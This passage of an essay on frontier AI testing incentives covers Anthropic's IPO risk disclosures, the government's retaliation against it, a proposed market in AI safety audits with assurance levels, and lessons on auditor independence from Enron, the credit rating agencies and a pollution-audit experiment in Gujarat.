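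A powerful customer can also punish a developer for being cautious. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan reported that by late October an appeals panel had upheld the designation and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerned limits on use rather than testing, but it shows other developers how an important customer can retaliate when a company refuses its demands.

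### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words on risk in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations showed that a model needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training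 by More Than a Month* (2026) reported from the prospectus that Anthropic had actually delayed training a new base model while it improved its protection against theft.

A leading developer has told investors, in a document for which it is legally liable, that careful testing can make it fall behind rivals. This supports the central claim of the race argument, but it doesn't measure the effect, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of because investors can't easily sue over a disclosed danger.

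Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November despite the warnings. Buyers may have read the warnings and decided that the likely profits outweighed the risks. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however large the disaster, but their gains have no such limit. They can therefore reasonably accept more risk than the public would. Large pension funds may be an exception because they invest across the whole economy and would lose heavily in a catastrophe.

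Anthropic's structure gives ordinary shareholders little power, whether they want shorter tests or longer ones. The company has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, and a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

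Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing had little about risks to everyone else. Testing would benefit more if listed developers had to state how long they tested each model, how much they spent on it and which planned tests they dropped. Shareholders could then sue over a false figure, which they can hardly do over a vague promise to take safety seriously.

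### A market in audits

Courts, insurers, customers and investors have trouble judging a test result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a market of private auditors who would do it for them. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would check a developer's safety and security claims against the evidence. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

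| Level | What the auditors do | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Soon, for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
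| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A hospital that can't interpret a virology score could still require an "AAL-2" audit in a contract, and an insurer could offer a lower premium for one. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to create demand by requiring audits and explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy frontier AI. They also wanted an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

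Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that might benefit from it, including Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to look at how similar markets have performed, but not to reject the proposal, since these organisations also know the practical difficulties.

### Who pays the auditor

Public companies have long paid their own financial auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The board's record suggests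 that such a body could expose poor work but might not prevent it.

Credit rating is a closer comparison, because AI auditors and rating agencies both have to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a competitor. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Falling house prices and poor models also contributed to the downgrades.

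AI auditors would depend on their clients even more than accounting firms do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, while only about five companies develop frontier models, so an AI auditor that loses one may lose a fifth of its market and the access it needs to do its work. Brundage and colleagues proposed standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Even the licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would depend on developers to hire them.

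An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

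AI developers could pay into a common fund for audits, and an independent body could choose each developer's auditor and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would work well for measurements such as how often a model resists a known jailbreak. It would work less well for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, since a second team can't measure that directly either and might make the same mistakes as the first.
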